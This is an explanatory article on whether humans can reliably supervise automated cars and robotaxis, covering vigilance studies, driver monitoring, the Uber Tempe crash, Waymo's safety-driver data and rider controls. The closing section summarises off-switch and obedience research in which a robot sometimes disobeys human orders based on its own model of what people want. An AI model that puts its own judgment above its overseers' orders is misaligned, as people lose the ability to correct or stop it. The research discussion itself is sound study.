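Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) describes videos the company later showed reporters of volunteers using phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. The article dates the filmed tests to 2013 and gives a top speed of 56 mph, so the company's accounts don't quite match. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the reporters that the company dropped the idea of driver takeover a couple of days after the nap. In a 2019 speech reported in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, he concluded that the better a driver-assistance system becomes,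 the more likely people are to trust it too much.

The trial is good evidence that instructions, a signed promise and a camera may not be enough to keep people attentive, even over a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because Waymo's accounts don't give the number of volunteers, how often each one looked away or how the same people behaved when driving by hand. Krafcik joined the company in 2015, after the trial, and the story supports the case for the product Waymo went on to sell.

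The cameras were there to record people and could not alert them in time. A volunteer who fell asleep needed an immediate alarm, which today's cars are more likely to provide.

### Drivers over weeks and months

Field studies of cars that people can buy give better measurements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had volunteers drive a Volvo for four weeks. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) counted two signs of inattention: handling electronics and taking both hands off the wheel.

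After four weeks with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, the volunteers were over twice as likely to show these signs as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The change was larger than with adaptive cruise control alone.

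A driver without a hand on the wheel may still be watching the road. The growth over time is more worrying than the figure of 12, because most takeover experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to show it.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports a later Volvo trial in which drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. IIHS also reports that some drivers multitasked more as they got used to the system, while others were more distracted with it from the start. A gradual loss of vigilance can't explain the second group, who seem to have decided that it was acceptable to do other things while the system was on.

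An MIT study of Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise also found drivers who stayed involved. Pnina Gershon, who led the study, found "a high degree of collaboration between the driver and the system", as quoted in American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). She had expected people to switch the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway. Passing control back and forth gives drivers something to do, but it doesn't show that they would catch an error between handovers.

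The best-known favourable result comes from a 2019 study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, which followed owners of 21 Teslas who had driven about 112,000 miles with Autopilot. The researchers searched nearly 19,000 switches from Autopilot to manual driving for ones that involved a tricky situation. They concluded that drivers had kept "functional vigilance", meaning that they still noticed and handled the situations that needed them.

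Tricky situations came up about once every nine miles, though, or every eight or nine minutes at motorway speed, which puts these owners on the safe side of Templeton's valley. An owner whose car needs help once a year is in a different position. The owners had also volunteered for cameras in their cars, and most were probably enthusiasts who knew Autopilot's faults. As with the openpilot recordings, counting takeovers leaves out the errors that drivers missed.

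A later MIT study, by Morando, Gershon and colleagues in 2021, found that Tesla drivers looked at the road less just before they switched Autopilot off than just after, when they were driving by hand. The two results are compatible because people can look away more often and still catch most problems, provided that the problems happen often enough to keep them wary and develop slowly enough to be caught at the next glance.

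### Why pilots are a poor comparison

Airline pilots supervise automation for hours, and flying is very safe. But Templeton notes that, except at landing, their task is simpler and they have plenty of time to fix a problem after taking over. The Driverless Future essay makes the same point about time and adds that pilots rarely need split-second reactions, while drivers often do. A pilot can usually take 10 seconds to work out what the autopilot is doing without harm, but a driver who takes that long may already have crashed.

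Pilots also train for supervision throughout their careers, and an airliner has a second pilot who can notice what the first has missed. But in 1988 the crew of a US airliner chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The alarm that should have warned them wasn't working, and 14 people died in the crash. Airlines later taught crews how attention drifts, and gave the pilot who isn't flying a more active role and the title "pilot monitoring".

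Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Car buyers usually get only an owner's manual. Some airline practices could carry over to paid safety drivers, who can work in pairs and take regular breaks, but it is much harder to see how they could help someone driving home alone.

### What a camera can see

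Carmakers have turned to driver monitoring instead. In the older method, a sensor detects whether the driver is touching or slightly turning the steering wheel, and the car gives a reminder if it detects neither. Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face, often with near-infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. If the driver doesn't look back, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings, and some cars eventually slow down or stop.

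Driver monitoring systems detect only behaviour. Jan Souman, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, says in TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024) that engineers infer awareness from signs such as eye movements because nobody can look inside a driver's head. A driver who stares at the road while planning dinner looks attentive, as did the Volvo drivers who watched an obstacle for several seconds and then hit it.

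Even the outward signs can be hard to read. Souman warns that makers design most monitoring systems for average-sized drivers in ordinary conditions, and that the systems may fail when posture is unusual or the light is difficult. A false alarm is a nuisance, but if the system wrongly classifies a sleeping driver as awake, the car may hand them control in an emergency. Measuring heart rate, breathing and pupil size could make the systems more accurate, though he expects some uncertainty to remain.

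Drivers do respond to attention reminders. *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* describes an IIHS study in which 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly prevented a stronger warning.

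But many drivers also learned when the reminders came and did other things in between. David Harkey, the IIHS president, said that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do." Bainbridge had described the same problem in control rooms, where managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but found that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

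A camera is a stricter check than a wheel sensor, because the driver at least has to face the road. UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver in countries that apply it, which don't include the United States. The car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds, and escalate if the driver doesn't respond. The stopped vehicle in the earlier motorway example was 5 seconds away, so a driver could hit it without having looked away long enough for a warning. The rule limits long lapses such as sleep or reading, but it can't ensure that the driver is looking when a sudden error happens.

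Two fatal crashes in the United States in 2024 involved Ford's BlueCruise, which has this kind of camera. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways as long as they watch the road. On 24 February, a Mustang Mach-E using it hit a stationary car in San Antonio at night and killed the other driver. On 3 March, another hit stationary cars in Philadelphia, also at night, and killed two people.

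NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, to avoid braking for things that weren't there. Both cars were travelling faster than 70 mph, so the driver was the only protection against a stopped car, in conditions where even an attentive person might see it late. If headlights reveal an unlit car 60 metres ahead, someone driving at 70 mph reaches it in 1.9 seconds, less than the average takeover time in simulators. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with killing while under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and a camera that checks only where a driver is looking can easily miss drunkenness.

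Tesla has loosened its monitoring. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of its supervised driving software would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel was illegal in nearly every American state, and the driver was still responsible for watching the road. Under this rule, the software determines when the driver can safely look away. If it has failed to detect a stopped lorry, it may treat the road ahead as clear and let the driver text.

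## Trained test drivers and how the two kinds of failure combine

Of all the people who supervise automated cars, safety drivers are the most like driving instructors. Their employer selects them, trains them, pays them to watch the road and can check whether they do. Two of the 26 safety drivers in China interviewed for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) had been driving instructors. If the driving-instructor comparison fails for safety drivers, it is unlikely to hold for ordinary car owners.

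### Multiplying two error rates

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a developer should have to show before testing on public roads. The supervisor must be alert, able to respond to a failure in time, and able to handle it adequately. A prompt response is not adequate if it steers the car into a parked lorry. The car's failures must also be ones that a person can supervise, which depends on the car as much as the driver. A low failure rate is not enough, because a car that lurches into the next lane once a year may be harder to supervise than one that brakes a little late every day.

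Koopman and Osyk treat the car and its driver as a single system, whose failures include the ones that get past both:

uncorrected failures per mile = the car's failures per mile × the miss rate

The table works through the formula with invented numbers, where a miss is a dangerous error that the driver fails to correct in time.

| The car fails once every | The driver misses | One uncorrected failure every |
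|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 500 | 500,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 500 | 5,000,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 500,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 200,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | Every one | 1,000,000 miles |

An ordinary driver has a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, by Templeton's figures. The car and driver in the first row would match that rate if every uncorrected failure caused such a crash. If the car fails a tenth as often, the pair should be ten times safer, as in the second row, but only if the driver stays as reliable as before. If the driver starts to miss 1 failure in 50, the improvement disappears. At 1 in 20, the public is exposed to two and a half times as many uncorrected failures as before, even though the software is much better.

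Improving the car therefore makes the pair less safe whenever the driver's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the car's failure rate falls. This effect is limited because a driver can't miss more than every failure, so one who starts by missing 1 in 500 can become at most 500 times worse. Once the car in the first row improves to less than one failure every 500,000 miles, it is safer with a sleeping driver than it originally was with an alert one. Templeton's "valley of danger" must lie between the car's original failure rate and that one.

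The formula leaves out crashes caused by other road users or by needless interventions. Federal investigators who examined Uber's test programme described a crash in which a safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, but steered into a parked car.

### Are the two errors independent?

In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton assumes that the car's errors and the safety driver's are roughly independent, but he is mostly considering whether the same moment is likely to make both fail. His assumption therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Koopman and Osyk's argument that supervision gets harder as the car matures. He agrees with them about complacency, so neither source supports assuming that the driver's lapses stay equally common over months of testing.

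Even Templeton's narrower claim needs checking. The formula doesn't assume that the car and driver fail independently, if the miss rate is measured from real failures. But a developer with few failures to study may estimate that rate from how well drivers do in general, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the same conditions make both the car and the driver more likely to fail.

Suppose a driver would miss 1 in 20 of the car's failures on dark, cluttered roads and 1 in 500 elsewhere, and the dark, cluttered roads make up 1% of the mileage. Averaged over all the miles, the miss rate is about 1 in 400. But if half the car's failures happen on those roads, the driver will miss about 1 in 38. Road conditions can also lead drivers to miss fewer failures, if people watch more closely in complicated traffic, as Templeton hopes. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the danger is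 obvious to the driver.

The miss rate can also rise even if the driver stays just as alert. Suppose a car has 100 failures in 100,000 miles. Ninety are easy to correct, and the driver misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The other ten are sudden, and the driver misses 1 in 10. If engineers fix all the easy ones, the miss rate rises from about 1 in 92 to 1 in 10. Uncorrected failures fall only from 1.09 to 1 per 100,000 miles, so a tenfold reduction in the software's failures makes the car and driver together only slightly safer.

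Measuring the miss rate directly takes a lot of driving. To be 95% confident that drivers miss fewer than 1 failure in 500, a developer would need to see them correct roughly 1,500 failures in a row. That takes 1.5 million miles if the car fails every 1,000 miles, and 15 million if it fails every 10,000. As the car improves, the developer therefore gets less evidence per mile about its drivers, while their attention becomes more doubtful.

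### The crash in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the most detailed public account of a safety driver's failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental software was on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

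| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
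| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for a second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Steers left |

The car detected the woman from about 350 feet (107 metres) away but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

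When the car finally detected the danger, its software relied on the safety driver to handle the emergency without immediately alerting her. If avoiding a crash needed very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited one second without sounding an alert, partly in case the threat was a false alarm and partly to let the driver take over. It would then brake firmly only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

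The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With the factory system working, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

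An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash too. Investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much better than the dashcam video suggests. In the video, the woman seems to appear only two seconds before impact. When police recreated the scene, an officer driving slowly towards it saw a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away, though the driving officer knew someone would be there.

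The car came out of a curve about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. The NTSB calculates that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped it in time. That estimate looks cautious, because with the grip that police measured, the car needed only about 22 metres to stop, which leaves about 2.6 seconds to react. Even a driver who took 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in simulators, would have slowed to about 15 mph by the point of impact, if we ignore the brakes' own delay.

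### Why she wasn't watching

The safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged, streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. She looked down so often that her lapses were dangerous even if they didn't coincide with difficult traffic. If the car's failures had come at random moments, about a third of them would have begun while she was looking down.

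The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, but Uber's car failed often. The driver had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times in automated mode. If the car needed a human to take over every 13 miles, as reported, she would have done so about 60 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car prompted her to take control, and she did so within three seconds.

So rare failures can't fully explain her behaviour. The gradual loss of attention that psychologists measure during a long watch can't either, because the show was already playing when the car reached the public road. She may have learned over many laps that most of the car's requests for help were harmless, and she may also have learned that nobody was checking on her.

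Uber had a camera pointed at the Tempe driver's face but could produce no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Supervisors seldom watched the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The true number of drivers breaking the rule was probably higher. The Tempe driver had a clean record and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

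Until autumn 2017, she would also have had a colleague beside her, who followed the car's route on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then replaced this second employee with a tablet that the driver could tap, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A colleague might have seen the pedestrian, and would almost certainly have noticed the television show. A driving instructor also has someone in the car who would notice, and few learners would put up with an instructor who watched television.

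### What Waymo's drivers prevented

One crash can't establish how often safety drivers fail, and Waymo's records from 2019 give a better idea of what they can do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix that year with safety drivers at the wheel. It lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

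The engineers also estimated what would have happened if the drivers had never intervened. For each disengagement, they simulated the car continuing from the same position and speed, using the software it had at the time. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they used a model to predict how that person would have braked or swerved, then checked whether the two would still have touched.

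With safety drivers on board, Waymo's cars had 19 real contacts. Simulations indicated that the drivers had apparently prevented another 27, for a total of 46. The drivers thus cut the contact rate by more than half, from about one every 133,000 miles to one every 321,000. They also seem to have made two of the 19 real collisions less severe, since the simulated outcomes were worse.

The next table includes these two among the simulated outcomes, as Schwall and colleagues do. It also includes one contact from 65,000 miles driven without a safety driver, when another car rear-ended the Waymo.

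| Type of contact | Happened | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hit another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles met while crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Vehicles travelling the same way touched sides | 1 | 9 |
| Another vehicle reversed into the Waymo | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on collision | 0 | 1 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist ran into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In most of the real collisions, someone ran into the back of Waymo's car, often while it was waiting at a junction. A supervisor can do little about that, so it would be wrong to conclude that Waymo's drivers missed 19 dangers out of 46. The drivers were much more successful when the danger was in front of them or to the side. In one case, a vehicle was coming the wrong way down their lane late at night. The safety driver avoided the collision, but in the simulation the Waymo braked to a stop and the other vehicle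 hit it at 29 mph.

Most of the prevented contacts started with somebody else's mistake. Only six of the simulated outcomes clearly involved the Waymo moving across another vehicle's path. In four of them it was turning right while someone tried to pass on the right, and in the other two it was moving sideways in front of another vehicle. The safety drivers took over all six times, but drivers who missed almost 4 in 10 such errors would still catch all six about one time in 20. These drivers were good at rescuing the car from other people's mistakes, but it is much less certain how often they would have missed the software's own errors.

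The test drivers did well even though these events were rare. One prevented contact every 226,000 miles is one every 9,000 hours at an average of 25 mph. A safety driver who spends 30 hours a week at the wheel would prevent one about every six years, so at least some of them evidently stayed alert through a lot of uneventful driving. However, the drivers took control much more often than they prevented a contact. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of disengagements, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Most were routine, but they gave the drivers practice in taking control.

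Waymo, which has an interest in the result, estimated the figure of 27 prevented contacts. Its model gives each simulated road user one fixed response, whereas a real person might have braked sooner or not at all. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative rather than definitive. The drivers probably prevented more than 27 contacts, because Waymo wanted to show that its software needed little human intervention and may have made generous assumptions about how well other road users would have avoided the car.

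### Reaction times that mislead

Trained drivers also seem to take over faster, and they probably made most of the real-car takeovers that averaged 1.14 seconds. But figures like this, including those researchers calculate from companies' disengagement reports in California, include only the cases a company recorded.

California's definition, quoted in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), covers switches to manual driving when the technology detects its own failure or when safe driving requires the person to take control immediately. Someone has to judge which switches were required for safety, and the company has a reason to want few of them counted.

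The starting point of the measurement matters just as much. In Tempe, the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Her takeover time was 0.18 seconds measured from the alert, which is shorter than any of the group averages in the simulator experiments, but almost 5.6 seconds measured from the car's first detection of the pedestrian. Short takeover times are therefore weak evidence that drivers notice silent failures early.

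### Crews, shifts and training

By 2018, many developers had similar rules for safety drivers. According to Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*, the drivers typically worked in pairs and spent about two hours at a time in the driver's seat. One watched the road with fingers lightly around the wheel and a foot over the pedals while the other monitored the software, and they swapped often.

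The second person in a test car spends much of the time looking at a laptop and usually has to shout a warning, which the driver then has to understand and act on. If a driver alone would miss 1 failure in 50 and the second person's warnings work for half of those, the pair misses 1 in 100. If both people watched the road, each missed 1 in 50 and their mistakes were independent, they would together miss only 1 in 2,500. The second person may help more by keeping the driver company. Templeton thinks a driver is unlikely to drift off completely beside a colleague, and the colleague can watch the road while the driver shifts position or rests their eyes for a couple of seconds.

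Shift limits probably reduce tiredness more than they reduce the vigilance decrement, which sets in long before a two-hour stint ends. Before the Tempe crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it cut the limit to 4 hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2. The new limits would not have helped the driver in Tempe, who had been driving for only about 45 minutes, though her shift had started about two and a half hours earlier. Two of Uber's other changes were more relevant. It brought back the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, then sends a report to a supervisor.

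Training alone would not have been enough either. Uber's drivers had at least three weeks of it, including a closed course where motorised dummies stepped out like jaywalkers, so the driver in Tempe had trained for almost exactly the hazard she missed. Axios reports that some instructors also create faults on purpose, for example by making the steering wheel turn hard left. This tests whether people can handle a failure, but it is a weaker test of whether they will be watching for one months later, without an instructor.

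The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends choosing test drivers with at least three years' driving experience, no serious recent traffic offences and a clean drug test. They should like new technology without trusting it naively, and should expect it to fail. They should start training in a classroom and on a closed course before supervising a car in traffic.

The group also recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing. It is strange to single out that stage, because the same guidance warns that supervising the car becomes harder as failures get rarer. Koopman and Osyk's formula also suggests that a miss rate that was harmless one month can become dangerous the next if it rises fast enough. A developer who removes the second person because the car has improved may be doing so when the first most needs help. Uber removed the second person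 after giving its drivers a tablet, when its car was not yet particularly good.

The consortium's guidance is voluntary, and these working rules date from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show what companies require of safety drivers in late 2026. Some developers now carry riders with no employee in the car. They need to supervise safety drivers mainly when they test new software or vehicles, or test in new cities.

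Safety drivers describe their job as depending more on judgement than on quick reactions. In 2022, Chu and colleagues spoke to drivers with six months to five and a half years of experience at eight Chinese companies. Their Level 4 cars did not hand over control in difficult situations, so the driver had to judge whether the car could cope and, if not, take over before the situation became dangerous.

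Companies and drivers did not always want the same thing from handovers between car and driver. A developer learns more if the car works through a difficult situation by itself, but the person inside is safer if they intervene early. Argo AI, which was developing automated cars for Ford, told its drivers "no heroes", meaning that they shouldn't let the car get too close to trouble before stepping in. The Chinese drivers felt they were carrying risks created by the software's developers, often without knowing who would be responsible if something went wrong. The researchers found volunteers for the study partly through personal contacts, so other drivers may see the job differently.

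They also said that they learned more from practice, failed attempts and talking to colleagues than from lessons. This is a sensible way to learn how an unreliable car behaves, but a better car makes fewer mistakes to learn from, and a software update may change those that remain. Even a driver who never looks away could then become worse at predicting when to step in.

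## What passengers and passenger-seat monitors can do

A safety driver who looks up in time can steer or brake. Robotaxi riders aren't allowed to use the steering wheel or brake pedal, and some robotaxis have neither. The employees who first monitored Tesla's robotaxis from the front passenger seat had little more than a button. It is doubtful that either group could override the car immediately, even if they were paying attention.

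### What a rider can ask for

Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describe the controls that riders have in three American services.

| Service | What the rider does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Taps "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | The car finds a safe spot to stop, unless the rider cancels |
| Waymo | Taps "Support" | An employee talks to the rider |
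| Zoox | Taps "Pull Over" on the touchscreen | An employee confirms the request by voice, then the car pulls over when it is safe |
| Zoox | Presses the emergency button overhead | The car calls an employee, perhaps after a brief delay, who can ask it to pull over |
| Tesla Cybercab | Taps "Pull Over" or presses the Stop button on the ceiling | The car stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can |
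| Tesla Cybercab | Pulls the door lever all the way up | The door unlatches and the car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at high speed it may pull over instead |

None of the three companies tells riders how many seconds a stop takes, though Tesla warns that pulling over may take longer on a highway.

Almost everything in the table is a request, which the car carries out when its software finds a safe opportunity, whereas a brake pedal slows the car as soon as somebody presses it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) when its rider sees a fallen cyclist 40 metres ahead, three seconds away, and acts after 1.5 seconds. Hard braking would stop the car about 9 metres short of the cyclist. If the rider's button only slowed the car gently, at 2 m/s², the car would hit the cyclist at about 22 mph. In a Zoox, an employee has to confirm the request first. If that takes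 10 seconds, the car travels 134 metres before it starts to pull over.

A request to pull over also relies on the software that made the mistake. If the car hasn't detected the cyclist, it may pull over towards the kerb where the cyclist is lying. An instructor's brake works even if the learner hasn't seen the danger.

Of the controls in the table, the Cybercab's door lever is the closest to a brake, but it also unlatches the door while the car is moving. In its guide, Tesla tells riders to use the lever only if they are in imminent danger or the car keeps going after they ask it to pull over, and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a deadly accident. Elsewhere in the guide, Tesla tells riders to use this mechanical release only when the car has lost power, and a frightened rider may not remember which instruction applies.

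Waymo's cars have a steering wheel, but riders may not use it. The ride stops if anyone touches it or sits in the driver's seat, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*. Zoox does provide direct controls in its test cars, which are Toyota Highlanders. Its safety guidance for those cars describes a brake pedal and a red dashboard button that ends automated driving (Zoox, 2025).

*Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, proposed something close to what riders now get. The car should first look for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic. If there is none, it should make a controlled stop in its lane. The proposal's examples of emergencies are a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, a bridge collapse and an earthquake. None of these is a driving error by the car, so the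 button has a different purpose from an instructor's brake.

A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommended an emergency stop, an emergency call or both, so a car with only a call button would comply. The group's director, Edward Straub, compared the feature to the buttons in a lift, which let people stop and ask for help although they don't control the lift (ANSI, 2020). The comparison fits the call button better than the stop, because a car that stops on the road, unlike a lift, can be hit from behind.

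### Riders as supervisors

Riders have no duty to watch the road, and robotaxi companies design for riders who aren't watching it. Waymo says its technology lets passengers "stay passengers". The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox's head of robot industrial design wanted an interior that "doesn't demand a rider's attention". Some riders will be asleep or drunk, and others take a robotaxi because they never learned to drive.

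Other passengers can't see the danger. Two of the four seats in a Zoox face backwards, so half the riders in a full car would have to turn round to see the road ahead. Blind riders may also have trouble with the controls. When Lucy Greco, who is blind, tried a Zoox in Las Vegas, she started to read the Braille on the emergency button, and the light pressure of her fingers placed a call to support (Evinced). Motional, another developer, gives its three rider buttons different shapes so that people with impaired vision can tell them apart, but the shapes don't help them decide when to press one.

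Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* bar children under 13 from riding and those aged 13 to 17 from riding alone. Zoox allows younger children with a parent or guardian, who must make sure they are properly belted. Any emergency button in a car that carries young children has to be safe even if a child can reach it.

Several experiments have measured what passengers notice or feel. None of them measured whether a passenger could prevent a crash.

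Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis*, drove 28 people through central Seoul in a taxi they believed was automated, with the driver hidden behind a partition. Passengers pressed a button on a phone whenever they felt anxious, and later explained why while watching a video of the ride. The main causes of anxiety were vehicles cutting in, turns close to other traffic, and pedestrians. Passengers were often more anxious in slow, crowded alleys than on faster roads.

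The experiment shows that passengers notice hazards, at least when researchers have asked them to report their anxiety. But a person drove the taxi smoothly and cautiously, and passengers were mostly anxious about other road users rather than a mistake by the taxi. One passenger was anxious because the taxi let every other car cut in. If each press had triggered an emergency stop, the taxi would have kept stopping in dense traffic for no good reason.

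Yoo and colleagues also tested a warning about an accident ahead, with one button to halt the car and another to call the control centre. Some passengers called, some halted the car and some pressed nothing. One had "kept waiting, not knowing how to respond". When the researchers asked what people would do if the taxi behaved abnormally, 41% of the answers were to contact the control centre and 38% were to force the car to stop. Contacting someone is sensible if the car takes a wrong turn, but it is too slow to prevent the car from hitting a pedestrian.

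For a second round, the researchers added an emergency stop, a horn and a sleep mode, the last because passengers had most wanted to sleep. They report that the new features reduced anxiety, though only seven people took part in that round. *Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) used data from similar rides in Seoul and Daejeon and found that the journey itself affected acceptance more than booking, pick-up or drop-off did. Neither study tested whether passengers would stop a taxi that was about to crash.

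In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, 20 younger and 20 elderly drivers rode as passengers in a simulated automated car and rated the safety of its braking from 0 to 100. Such ratings could help engineers choose a braking style, but the participants did not have to prevent a crash.

Brain recordings might make the button unnecessary and save the time it takes to move a hand. *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles* (2024) proposes that electrical signals from a passenger's scalp could help the car recognise danger. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) continue this work in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*. The passenger would still have to be looking at the road, and the car would have to distinguish a real threat from the kind of worry that passengers in Seoul felt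 at every cut-in.

The closest evidence on crashes comes from Volvo's test track, where some supervising drivers hit an object they had seen well in advance. Riders with a touchscreen and no instructions would presumably do worse.

### Whether every rider should have a brake

Giving every rider a real brake would deal with the delay, but it would also let any rider stop the car in a dangerous place. Hard braking can hurt people even without a collision. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* describes robot buses that brake suddenly whenever their sensors detect a risk, and notes that this makes standing passengers more likely to fall.

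Even a stop at the roadside can be frightening on a fast road. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit, drove onto a highway and tried to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph, according to a social-media post quoted in the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. A rider with a brake might have stopped the car in a traffic lane.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision never makes the expected result worse, because they stop only the bad plans. If the person makes mistakes, whether the robot should wait depends on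 how often they are wrong and how uncertain the robot is.

To apply this to a car, suppose, with invented numbers, that driving on gains 1 point on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and loses 500 points on the remaining one, when the car is about to crash. Stopping always scores 0.

| Who can stop the car | Share of crashes stopped | Needless stops | Average total over 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
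| Nobody | None | None | 499 |
| A perfect judge | All | None | 999 |
| A fairly good rider | Half | 1 in 10 safe occasions | 649 |
| A nervous rider | Half | 3 in 10 safe occasions | 449 |

The nervous rider prevents as many crashes as the fairly good one, but interrupts so many safe trips that everyone would be better off if the rider had no brake. If stopping is itself dangerous, as in a motorway lane, a rider needs even better judgment for the brake to be worthwhile.

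Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use almost the same case, in which an automated car takes a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch", but add that the argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The passenger needs to be able to judge the situation, but doesn't need to be able to drive.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to work out what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot's model of the person is right, that robot does better on average, but only because it sometimes disobeys. For example, a car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

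That advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys too rarely, and may do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

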